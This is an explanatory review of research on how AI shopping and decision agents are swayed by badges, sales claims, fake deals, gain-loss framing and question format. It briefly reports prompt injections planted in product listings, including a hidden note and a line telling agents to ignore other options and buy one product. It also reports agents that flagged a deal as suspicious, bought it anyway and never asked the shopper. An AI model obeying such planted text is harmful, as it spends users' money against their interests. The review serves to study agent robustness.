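The difference matters to the user because a price-equivalent approximates how much extra they could end up paying. For headphones that cost $130, the claim of 10,000 customers offsets a premium of about $17. A buyer might reasonably pay something for evidence of popularity, but the seller can make that claim for free and the agent cannot check it. When prices are equal, the agent picks the product with the scarcity line almost as often, but that line would cost the same buyer about $2.

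The meaning of a claim had some effect on GPT-4o's choices. On a coffee machine, the line about audio experts was worth 1.9%, while a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%. When Buecheler and colleagues compared the 10,000-customer claim with a neutral sentence of similar length, the claim still had a price-equivalent of 10.6%, so most of its value came from its content rather than the extra text.

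They also showed that a seller could use the method to choose its wording. For each of five pairs of headphones, they estimated the effect of nine possible sentences and selected the strongest, which was always an expert endorsement. In a fresh set of trials, the selected sentence had an effect 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.0% for one pair of headphones to more than 26% for another. Rewording the request changed the figures for strong cues by up to about eight percentage points. The broad ranking was more stable, although two of the strongest cues swapped places under one wording. The researchers used only six product pairs in each of two categories, and GPT-4o is an old model.

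### Why the prices are hard to compare between models

It is tempting to use price-equivalents to rank models by how gullible they are. The trouble is that a price-equivalent depends on how much a model cares about price as well as on how much it likes the cue. A simple model of choice makes this clear:

S(g) = F(δ − λg)

Here δ is the pull of the cue, λ is the model's sensitivity to price, and F is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. The share is therefore one half when g = δ/λ, which is the price-equivalent. If a cue has a pull of 6 and the model's price sensitivity is 0.5 per percentage point, the price-equivalent is 12%. With the same pull and a price sensitivity of 2, it would be only 3%.

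Buecheler and colleagues measured price sensitivity separately by offering each model two identical products without any cue and raising the price of one. At a 10% premium, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive product 1% of the time, while Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also still favoured the product with 10,000 customers when it cost more than twice as much. This doesn't show that popularity claims have an unusually strong effect on Nova Micro, because almost any cue that influences a model with such low price sensitivity will have a very large price-equivalent.

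GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a fairer comparison. The expert endorsement was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude. The researchers attribute Claude's low figure to its high price sensitivity, but GPT-4o is about as price-sensitive when there is no cue. Much of the gap is probably due to the endorsement influencing Claude less, since at equal prices Claude chose the endorsed product in only 75% of trials and GPT-4o chose it in all of them.

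Models can respond differently to sales wording even when prices are equal. GPT-4o chose the product with "only a few left" 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 19% of the time. A seller who added that line would gain sales from GPT-4o but lose sales from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The audit's low estimate for the first slot, mentioned earlier, also comes from comparing identical products without cues. When prices were equal, the models chose almost entirely by position. But GPT-4o stopped choosing the first product once it cost 1.0% more. That threshold was 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and at least 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly respond to price.

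For most of these models, then, position was a strong tie-breaker, but a small price difference could outweigh it. This is unlikely to hold on an ordinary shopping page. When two products are identical, any price difference is an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one, but when brands and features differ, a 2% difference is easier to outweigh. This may be one reason why ACES estimated such high values for position and badges. According to its formula, "Overall Pick" would offset a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model, though this estimate is as rough as the formula's figure for the top row.

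### Cues that lead to a wrong answer

None of these experiments can show for certain that an agent chose badly, because the products were nearly equal or had no agreed ranking. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasRecBench, a test with right answers. In its shopping part, one product meets every requirement in the user's request and each alternative misses exactly one. The researchers attach a sales claim to one of the alternatives and count how often the model still picks the correct product.

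Popularity claims lowered accuracy most consistently. When a wrong product was advertised as having more than 10,000 sales in the last month, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the test. It fell by 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19.5 for GPT-4o and 18.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Attributing the wrong product to an invented prestige brand lowered each model's accuracy by between 5.5 and 10 points. Urgent sales wording, such as a flash sale notice, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but had little effect on the other three models.

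Small differences in this benchmark are weak evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any sales claim varied from 72.0% to 94.0% between runs of the shopping task. Still, a drop of almost 30 points in accuracy with a popularity claim is hard to dismiss, and all four models moved in the same direction.

The effect of a false endorsement depended heavily on the quality gap between the options. In a hiring version of the test, GPT-4o had to find the candidate who met all three criteria for a job. When a rival met two, a false endorsement of that rival cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When the rivals met only one, accuracy stayed at about 99% with or without the endorsement. This agrees with the ABxLab results and limits the harm, because a cue is most likely to mislead an agent when the wrong choice is only slightly worse. However, a product that misses just one of the user's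 requirements may still be useless to that user.

### More reasoning helps with some cues

Tang and colleagues also compared a standard 14-billion-parameter model with a version trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version was better at resisting blunt commands. When a product description told the model to ignore the other options and buy that product, accuracy fell to 8.5% for the standard model and 45.0% for the reasoning version. With the popularity claim, both versions scored 66.5%, although the reasoning version was more accurate without it (87.5% versus 82.5%).

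These are small and fairly old models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These six newer models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store and chose one of two products in each of six categories. Half of the 3,600 agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set high, for a total of 21,600 choices.

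One group of agents found a product already selected in each category. Another group saw a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers call the preselection an automatic nudge because it works on people who do not stop to think, and the label a reflective nudge because it works only if the buyer considers it. They varied which product received the nudge, so an agent that ignored it would pick the nudged product half the time.

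Preselecting a product and giving it a satisfaction label were both very effective nudges. Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with high reasoning. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% of the time with high reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences work on agents but does not make them more robust.

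The same numbers could also reflect good reasoning. A preselected box is almost no evidence of which tomatoes are better, so an agent that thinks harder should be more willing to change it. High customer satisfaction is a fairly good reason to choose one of two similar products over the other, so the agent should also follow a label that reports it more often. But the store's label was unfounded, and thinking more about it does not reveal that.

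The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. With high reasoning, the share of trials in which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, about the rate expected of an agent that ignored the preselection. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed much less. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label more often when it reasoned, 99% of the time compared with 91%. The researchers found these differences by model size only after looking at the results, so they treat them as tentative.

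### The fake deal

A false claim is easier to catch when it looks implausible. On 14 and 15 November 2026, a journalist writing for Search Engine Journal had nine recent models buy six kinds of Christmas present from lists of ten made-up products. One listing in each list was an obvious fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. The fake scented candle, for example, cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40.

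The models bought the fake on 37% of the trips where it was available:

| Model | Company | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic | 60% |

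Each company's strongest model in the test did best, and Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips. But capability doesn't fully explain the results, because at both Google and OpenAI the mid-range model bought the fake more often than the cheaper, faster one. The journalist suspects that something in Anthropic's training taught Opus to look for such traps, but has no direct evidence.

The fake had the highest rating, a very large number of reviews and by far the lowest price, so an agent that weighed those numbers in the usual way would buy it. The mistake was to take the numbers at face value, which is a different failing from giving too much weight to a badge. Irrelevant context still made the mistake more likely. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was first in the list and 34% of the time when it was anywhere else. They also bought it more often when the request was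 for the best value (53%) than when it included no preference (19%).

Most of the ordinary sales wording in the test had very little effect. On trips without the fake, the product with a 4.9-star rating accounted for 78% of purchases and a product with a lower price for 16%. AI shoppers chose a listing with an award 25 times out of 2,915, and one with a crossed-out "was" price once. The Wirecutter endorsement had a much larger effect in ABxLab, where there was often no better-rated alternative. A hidden note telling AI shoppers to pick a particular product worked on only 14 of 6,156 trips, always with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

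This was one journalist's experiment with invented products and a single type of fake. It tested the models directly, so it left out any checks companies build into their shopping apps, and the article does not give version numbers for the Claude models. It is still some of the most recent evidence, and the gap between Opus and the other eight models is too large to be due to chance.

In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet, for instance, noted that an air fryer's price was low enough to be a trap, found nothing else in the listing to confirm this, and bought it. The models had a tool for asking the shopper a question before they paid, but they used it ten times across those 315 cases, and all ten questions were about slipper sizes.

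## The same facts described in different words

Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts, unlike a badge or a sales line, which adds a claim to a listing. A framing effect occurs when the new description changes an agent's decision.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known example in 1981. An outbreak threatens 600 people, and there are two possible responses. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. People tend to choose the first. But when the same response is described as one in which 400 people will die for certain, people tend to choose the gamble.

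A travel agent built on a language model could face the same problem. If it reads on one site that 85% of passengers make a connection, and on another that 15% miss a different one, it should treat the two connections as equally risky.

### When two descriptions are equivalent

A fair test needs two descriptions with the same options, outcomes and probabilities. Readers should also be able to work out each description from the other without guessing. Even the outbreak problem may fail this second condition. Chandramouli and Gernand point out in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) that "200 people are saved" does not specify that the other 400 die.

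*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) has a larger gap of this kind, and it reports one of the biggest framing effects in the field. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to vote for option A or option B. Anyone who votes A survives, and anyone who votes B dies unless more than half vote B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording opened by saying that A-voters survive, and in 68.8% when it said that everyone survives if more than half vote B.

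The two wordings leave different facts unstated, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. The first omits that a majority for B saves everyone. The second leaves it implicit that A is always safe and omits what happens in an exact tie. A model has to infer what is missing, so the 64.5-point difference probably reflects both a framing effect and differences in what the models inferred.

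### Advice about the same odds

It is easier to check that two descriptions are equivalent when they use simple probabilities, since a 60% chance of success is by definition a 40% chance of no success. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used such probabilities in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* to build FrameBench-HPS, a set of 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each scenario someone is considering a serious step, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement.

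The researchers presented every scenario with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third wording, meant to be neutral, gives the probability of a positive outcome. Seven models answered each prompt separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

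A complete group consists of one model's valid answers to all three wordings of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in 42 groups (0.63%).

| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
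| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, raises the average considerably. The other six average about 27%.

When the advice changed, it was usually more cautious under the loss wording. In 1,301 groups the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said "no" under the loss wording. In another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all changes. The models also rated the proposed step as riskier under the loss wording, and the difference was largest when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, it was 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 points at 80%.

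Random variation explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a gain-framed run and a loss-framed run disagreed 34.3% of the time. The new style made little difference to the overall result but affected individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of these gain-loss comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, which reverses their order in the table. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for showing that framing effects are common than for ranking models.

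### What "uncertain" means for a purchase

A person who asks for advice can read an uncertain answer and make up their own mind. An agent has to do something with that answer, so the effect of the wording depends on how its software handles the model's uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of how often wording would change what an agent does. If the agent acted only on a "yes", the wording would decide whether it acted in 11% to 13% of groups. If it acted unless the model said "no", the figure would be 20% to 22%. These figures are ranges because the published counts do not break down 129 changes by direction. If the agent asked the user whenever the model was uncertain, the wording would decide whether it asked in 32% of groups.

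Suppose a user wants to book a non-refundable room for an outdoor festival. If the forecast gives a 60% chance that the festival will go ahead, the agent might be unsure and ask the user. If the forecast gives the same odds as a 40% chance of cancellation, the agent might drop the plan, and the user may never learn that booking was a reasonable option. A benchmark that counted only reversals from "yes" to "no" would miss this change from asking the user to dropping the plan.

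An unsure agent also may not check with the shopper. In the Christmas shopping test described earlier, models that found a deal suspicious almost never used their tool for asking the shopper a question.

### Rewriting the story around the facts

Most real descriptions of the same facts differ in more than whether they mention success or failure. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested broader rewrites with FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option scenarios drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles.

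The benchmark rewrites them in three ways that are supposed to preserve the facts:

- value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that a value such as security or independence stands out
- a temporal slice stresses either the short-term or the long-term consequences of an option
- narrative vividness describes an option as a concrete, immediate action

Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, which matches the overall rate for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two models in the main test had overall rates of 21.9% and 32.3%. The table also shows, in brackets, how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decision.

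| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

These small models often changed their decisions when a paraphrase changed only the vocabulary, and vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. Stressing a value added 15 to 26 percentage points to the rate of changed decisions, and stressing a time horizon added 7 to 18.

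The rates also come from a stress test, in which the researchers first recorded which option a model preferred, then wrote the new version to favour the other one. Rewrites that did not target the model's preference would presumably change fewer decisions.

More seriously, some rewrites seem to change the facts. In one of the researchers' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Whether the post is harmful is surely relevant to whether a moderator should remove it. The temporal rewrites had their largest effect in medical triage, where Llama changed 78.8% of its decisions. But triage depends on urgency, so a model has good reason to respond when one option is described as having immediate effects and the other distant ones. An AI judge and three human annotators rated the rewrites highly for preserving facts, but these examples suggest that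 they were lenient.

FRAGILE therefore shows that emphasis can change a model's decisions much more than a plain paraphrase does, but its flip rates are too high to use as estimates of the effect of framing alone.

### A treat or a routine purchase

Shoppers can also describe the same purchase in different ways. Someone might buy jam as a treat or because the last jar is empty. Consumer researchers call the first purchase hedonic and the second functional. People usually pay more attention to quality in hedonic purchases and to price in functional ones. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

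In one study, 12 models received pairs of products from 100 categories, each with a cheaper standard version and a better premium one. A neutral request said only that the user needed the product. Other requests added a hedonic or functional cue about why or how the user was shopping. The full dataset has 140,000 trials.

The theory behind the test gives each product a value:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

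Suppose standard jam costs £3 and has a quality score of 50, while fancy jam costs £5 and scores 70. If each quality point is worth £0.10 to the buyer, the extra 20 points are worth £2, which equals the difference in price. If the buyer thinks of the jam as a treat and values each point at £0.15, the extra points are worth £3, and the fancy jam is the better buy.

As expected, the models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the request contained a hedonic cue as when it contained a functional one. A request with neither cue produced choices much closer to those made with a hedonic cue than to those made with a functional one, so the models leaned towards premium products unless something in the request suggested thrift.

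The models followed the human pattern less closely in how they weighed price against quality. For the ten models where it was possible, Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality separately to see how strongly each affected the choice. The hedonic version made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of combinations of model and cue. It did the opposite on both counts in 12%, and in the remaining 62% only one of the two changed as predicted. An agent may therefore choose the expensive jam for a treat without judging any better whether the extra quality is worth the money.

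Many of the cues were relevant to the choice, though. One functional cue described a routine replacement "without overpaying", which implies that price matters. A user who mentions a treat is also indicating what they want. The fairest test of irrelevant context is the payment cue, in which the user pays with either a gift card or a checking account and keeps any money left over. It had the smallest effect, but the gift card still raised the share of premium choices by 36%. Even this cue isn't perfectly neutral, because a gift card balance is usually less flexible than money in the bank.

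Reasoning at length did not make any of four Qwen models less sensitive to the cues, and it made two of them more sensitive. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both with reasoning on, responded more strongly on average than the largest of those Qwen models. Sun and colleagues suggest that capable models may be inferring what the user wants from small clues. If so, some of this sensitivity is a useful skill applied to too little evidence.

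### Could the wording be a hint?

The same doubt applies to gain and loss wording, because people rarely choose their words at random. Someone who says that a treatment fails 40% of the time, rather than that it works 60% of the time, may be worried about it or know something bad about it. A listener who becomes more cautious is responding to that hint, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. As with a reliable badge, responding to the hint would not be a bias.

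FrameBench-HPS cannot rule this out. Repeated runs show that the effect is larger than noise, and paraphrases show that it does not depend on one template, but an effect caused by a hint would pass both checks. The prompts also leave a lot to guess. The startup prompt omits how much the investor could gain and how they feel about losing $8,000. A user who mentions the chance of failure may well be nervous, and more cautious advice could suit them. Probability canonicalisation, which states both chances in one sentence, removes most of the effect, but it would also remove any hint.

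FRAGILE has a similar weakness, because a narrator who dwells on safety gives the reader a reason to care about safety. Its paraphrases control for changes in wording but not for what the new emphasis might imply.

Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment is harder to explain as models picking up hints from the wording. They wrote four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a safe option and a gamble, and gave six models a gain and a loss version of each. All the scenarios give the size of every possible outcome, and two also give an exact chance, which leaves much less for the wording to hint at. The models still chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Even if a model can infer how the speaker feels about losses, that seems a weak explanation for a gap of 79 points.

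Those models all answered without a separate reasoning step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on gambles with explicit payoffs and probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while models trained for mathematical reasoning were not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the less sensitive models, yet it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups in FrameBench-HPS. One explanation is that reasoning protects a model from framing when it can calculate an answer, but protects it much less when the question omits the payoffs.

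That comparison needs some caution because Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its preference reverses between the gain and loss versions. This scoring makes sense if a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing $100, but changing the outcome is a different test from describing the same outcome in two ways.

A cleaner test would tell the model that a coin toss chose the wording, so that the wording could no longer be a hint. The prompts in FrameBench-HPS and FRAGILE do not do this.

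How much a shopping agent should read into wording depends on who wrote it. A user who mentions the chance of failure may have chosen those words for a reason. But an airline that advertises its punctual flights and leaves out its late ones is trying to sell tickets, and a forecast page may use the same template every day. An agent that treats such wording as honest advice is making a mistake, even if the same habit works well with its user.

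### From answering to acting

In nearly all of these tests, the model gives a single answer and cannot search or buy anything. An agent can look for more information before it decides, which should help if the extra facts affect its decision more than the original wording does.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested a simple version of this. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with information about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often each model chose the safe option when the options were worded as gains and when they were worded as losses.

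| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

With two cards, the gap shrank in every model, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with four cards than with none. Of the 18 results with cards, including those with three, only two were clearly within 10 points of zero.

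The improvement may also look larger than it is. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they would have pushed models towards the safe option whatever the wording. Some cards also described outcomes as both kept and lost, which may have weakened the original frame. A real agent that reads several pages could benefit similarly if the pages describe the odds in different ways, but not if they all copy the seller's wording.

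There is less evidence from models that take actions, and it is more mixed. In *Advertising to Agents*, models chose between two software tools based on their descriptions. When one description stressed the outcome the tool would deliver, models chose that tool 73% of the time on average, ranging from 53% for Claude to 97% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Wording can therefore affect which tool an agent uses, but a description that stresses results may tell the model something new, so it is closer to sales wording than to pure framing.

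*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested gain and loss wording on agents that bid in auctions. In one type of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The agents tended to bid too little, and they did so more when the instructions gave them a starting sum and described the outcomes as losses from it. Gain wording had small effects that varied between models. Explaining how the payoffs worked helped the agents more than any change in gain or loss wording. This fits the pattern in the card experiment that wording can influence an agent most when the agent knows little else about its options.

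## How the question is asked and which alternatives are shown

An agent's choice can also depend on the form of the question. A developer who wants an agent to choose a hotel can have the model score each hotel out of ten, compare two at a time, pick one from the whole list, or estimate the most the user would pay for each. These methods can lead to different choices even when the facts and their wording stay the same. If the model's assessment of what suits the user were stable, all four would lead to the same hotel, apart from random variation.

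*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compared choosing from a full list with choosing between two options at a time, using items that have one correct option. In 22% to 38% of the cases where the models picked a wrong option from the full list, the correct option would still have won every two-way comparison, so a tournament between pairs would have got those items right.

### Two ways to ask what a flight is worth

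Stated prices are a good way to test for such disagreements because answers in dollars can be added and subtracted. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question. An item query describes one item, such as a flight, without a price and asks for the most the user would pay for it. An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer means the user prefers the second offer, since its price would have to rise to make the two equally attractive.

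The hypothesis is that one set of dollar values explains both kinds of answer. Let U(x) be the value of item x to the user, and let an offer be worth that value minus its price. For item x at price p and item y at price q, the model's average answers should then be:

item query about x: U(x)

offer-pair query from x to y: [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

The values themselves can be anything. A model may overvalue short flights and still pass, as long as it does so consistently.

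Suppose flight A takes six and a half hours and costs $360, while flight B takes five hours and costs $420. When given item queries, a model estimates on average that the user would pay up to $400 for A and $450 for B. By these estimates, A would leave the user $40 better off (400 − 360) and B $30 better off (450 − 420), so an agent that relied on them would book A. When given an offer-pair query, the same model estimates that B could cost $25 more before the user stopped preferring it, so an agent that relied on this answer would book B.

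The test of price-adjusted differences compares these two results. B is $10 behind A in the item queries and $25 ahead in the offer-pair query, so the discrepancy is 25 − (−10) = $35, or 9% of the average price of the two flights.

The test of path sums uses only offer-pair queries. Flight M, added for this test, takes five and a half hours and costs $390. If the model puts M $20 ahead of A and B $15 ahead of M, then B should be $35 ahead of A. The direct comparison put B $25 ahead, a difference of $10.

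Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of values that best fits all the answers. In the example without flight M, the best fit is about $388 for A and about $462 for B, which misses each of the three answers by about $12. The researchers calculated the typical miss for each set of real answers, then used resampling to check whether random variation alone could have produced a miss that large.

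### Results for flights, apartments and hotels

The audit covered six models and three types of purchase, with three user descriptions for each type, making nine groups of questions per model. Ford and colleagues asked each model each of 300 questions 15 times. Five models failed the consistency test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

The table gives the typical miss as a percentage of the average listed price. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons between item queries and offer-pair queries. They show how often the two disagreed by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

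| Model | Miss, flights | Miss, apartments | Miss, hotels | Disagreed | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

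Qwen's rate of disagreement was low because its answers varied so much from call to call that the test could less often rule out chance. Its misses were similar in size to the other models' or larger, so the low rate does not make it the most consistent model.

The hotel figures, which look alarming, come from unusual questions about only three rooms. The rooms had 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars and no other description, and were offered at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. A model has to guess a lot to put a price on "a 2.8-star room". The hotel calculation also had only three values to fit 23 answers, while the flight calculation had 19 values for 38 answers and could fit inconsistent answers more closely.

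Large dollar errors seldom changed which hotel came out ahead. Of the 19 clear reversals across all models, 12 involved flights, six involved apartments and only one involved hotels. The hotel offers probably differed too much for even a large error to reverse their order. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, with five in 18 flight comparisons.

Path sums were less of a problem, with at most four clear reversals in 96 comparisons for any model. But small errors can accumulate over many steps. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues split a change in flight time or apartment size into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The gap between the path sum and the direct answer grew from 8.3% of the price at two steps to 36.2% at 16 with GPT-OSS 120B, and from 5.7% to 17.1% with Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are rough because the test used only four paths, but they are a reason not to value the options in a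 long list by adding up comparisons between neighbours.

The audit can't show which answer is closer to what the user wants, because it involved no people. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and Ford and colleagues did not measure whether the models were less consistent. Some of the disagreement may come from the item query. The researchers treat its answer as the value of the flight compared with buying nothing, but the prompt does not specify that comparison, so a model could reasonably answer with a fair market price instead.

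### Prices inferred from choices

A developer can infer a price from a model's choices instead of asking the model for one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this with 240 choices between hotel rooms that differ in price and in features such as a harbour view. If a model treats a room with the view as equal to a cheaper room without it, the price difference is what the view is worth to the model.

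*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) applied a similar method to 28 models and 179 real New York hotels. At a reference price of $250 a night, an extra point on a ten-point review score was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $500 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano and $1,071 to Phi-4 Mini. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393.

No sensible traveller would pay $1,071 a night for one more review point on a $250 room. Like the price-equivalents of badges, this figure is high partly because the model responds weakly to price. The dollar amounts also shifted when Kireyev changed the task format, although the ordering of the models he retested held up. Inferred prices are therefore useful for comparing how models trade price against quality, but an agent should not treat them as the user's spending limit.

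### Close scores and definite winners

A model can seem much more or less sure of its judgment depending on whether it is asked for a score or a winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of written answers chosen to be closely matched. Each model scored every answer separately 50 times and compared every pair 50 times.

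The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the models regularly named a winner when they compared the same answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against that pair's majority verdict. For each model, eight of the 29 pairs had more than 20% of their verdicts go against the majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so position bias may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

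A near-tie in scores doesn't always mean the model has no preference. For eight pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 comparisons, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for ten pairs. When a model scores almost everything 9 or 10, the scale leaves little room to show small but real differences, which a direct comparison can pick up.

If a shopping agent keeps only the name of the winner, a user who reads "I chose the Riverside Hotel" can't tell whether it would have won every time or 28 times out of 50. Repeating the comparison would reveal this, but in Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

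### One noisy ranking or several clear ones

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that this kind of inconsistency arises because a model draws on several rankings, each coherent on its own. Researchers usually treat it as random error around a single ranking, in which each option has a fixed score and enough repeated comparisons recover the true order.

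Suppose an agent compares hotels A, B and C in pairs, ranking them by price (A, B, C), location (B, C, A) or comfort (C, A, B), each a third of the time. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of their comparisons. The overall preferences form a cycle, although each comparison followed a sensible ranking. Voters can produce the same cycle in an election, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

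A single ranking with random noise cannot produce this pattern. Under such a ranking, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on seven open-weight models, which compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule more often than any single noisy ranking would allow. This remained true when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

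The researchers then estimated how many rankings each model seemed to use. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the moral dilemmas, and OLMo 3 7B needed about three and a half for the jokes. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the estimate was a single ranking, so multiple rankings can't explain the inconsistency in those cases. One possible explanation is that a model might consider different features depending on which two options it is comparing.

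Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the conflicting values of the many people whose writing and feedback shaped the model. This is plausible for jokes and moral dilemmas but less convincing for half-lives, which have one correct order. Two of the models still needed more than four rankings for half-lives, and they may instead have switched between different ways of guessing.

A fixed mixture of rankings also cannot explain what Ford and colleagues found. Suppose a model answers as a bargain hunter half the time, valuing flights A and B at $380 and $400, and as a comfort seeker the other half, valuing them at $420 and $500. The average values are $400 and $450, a difference of $50, which is also the average of the two separate differences, $20 and $80. Averages from such a mixture would therefore pass both of Ford and colleagues' tests. To fail them, the model must value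 the flights differently depending on the question, perhaps because it answers as a bargain hunter more often when the question takes one form.

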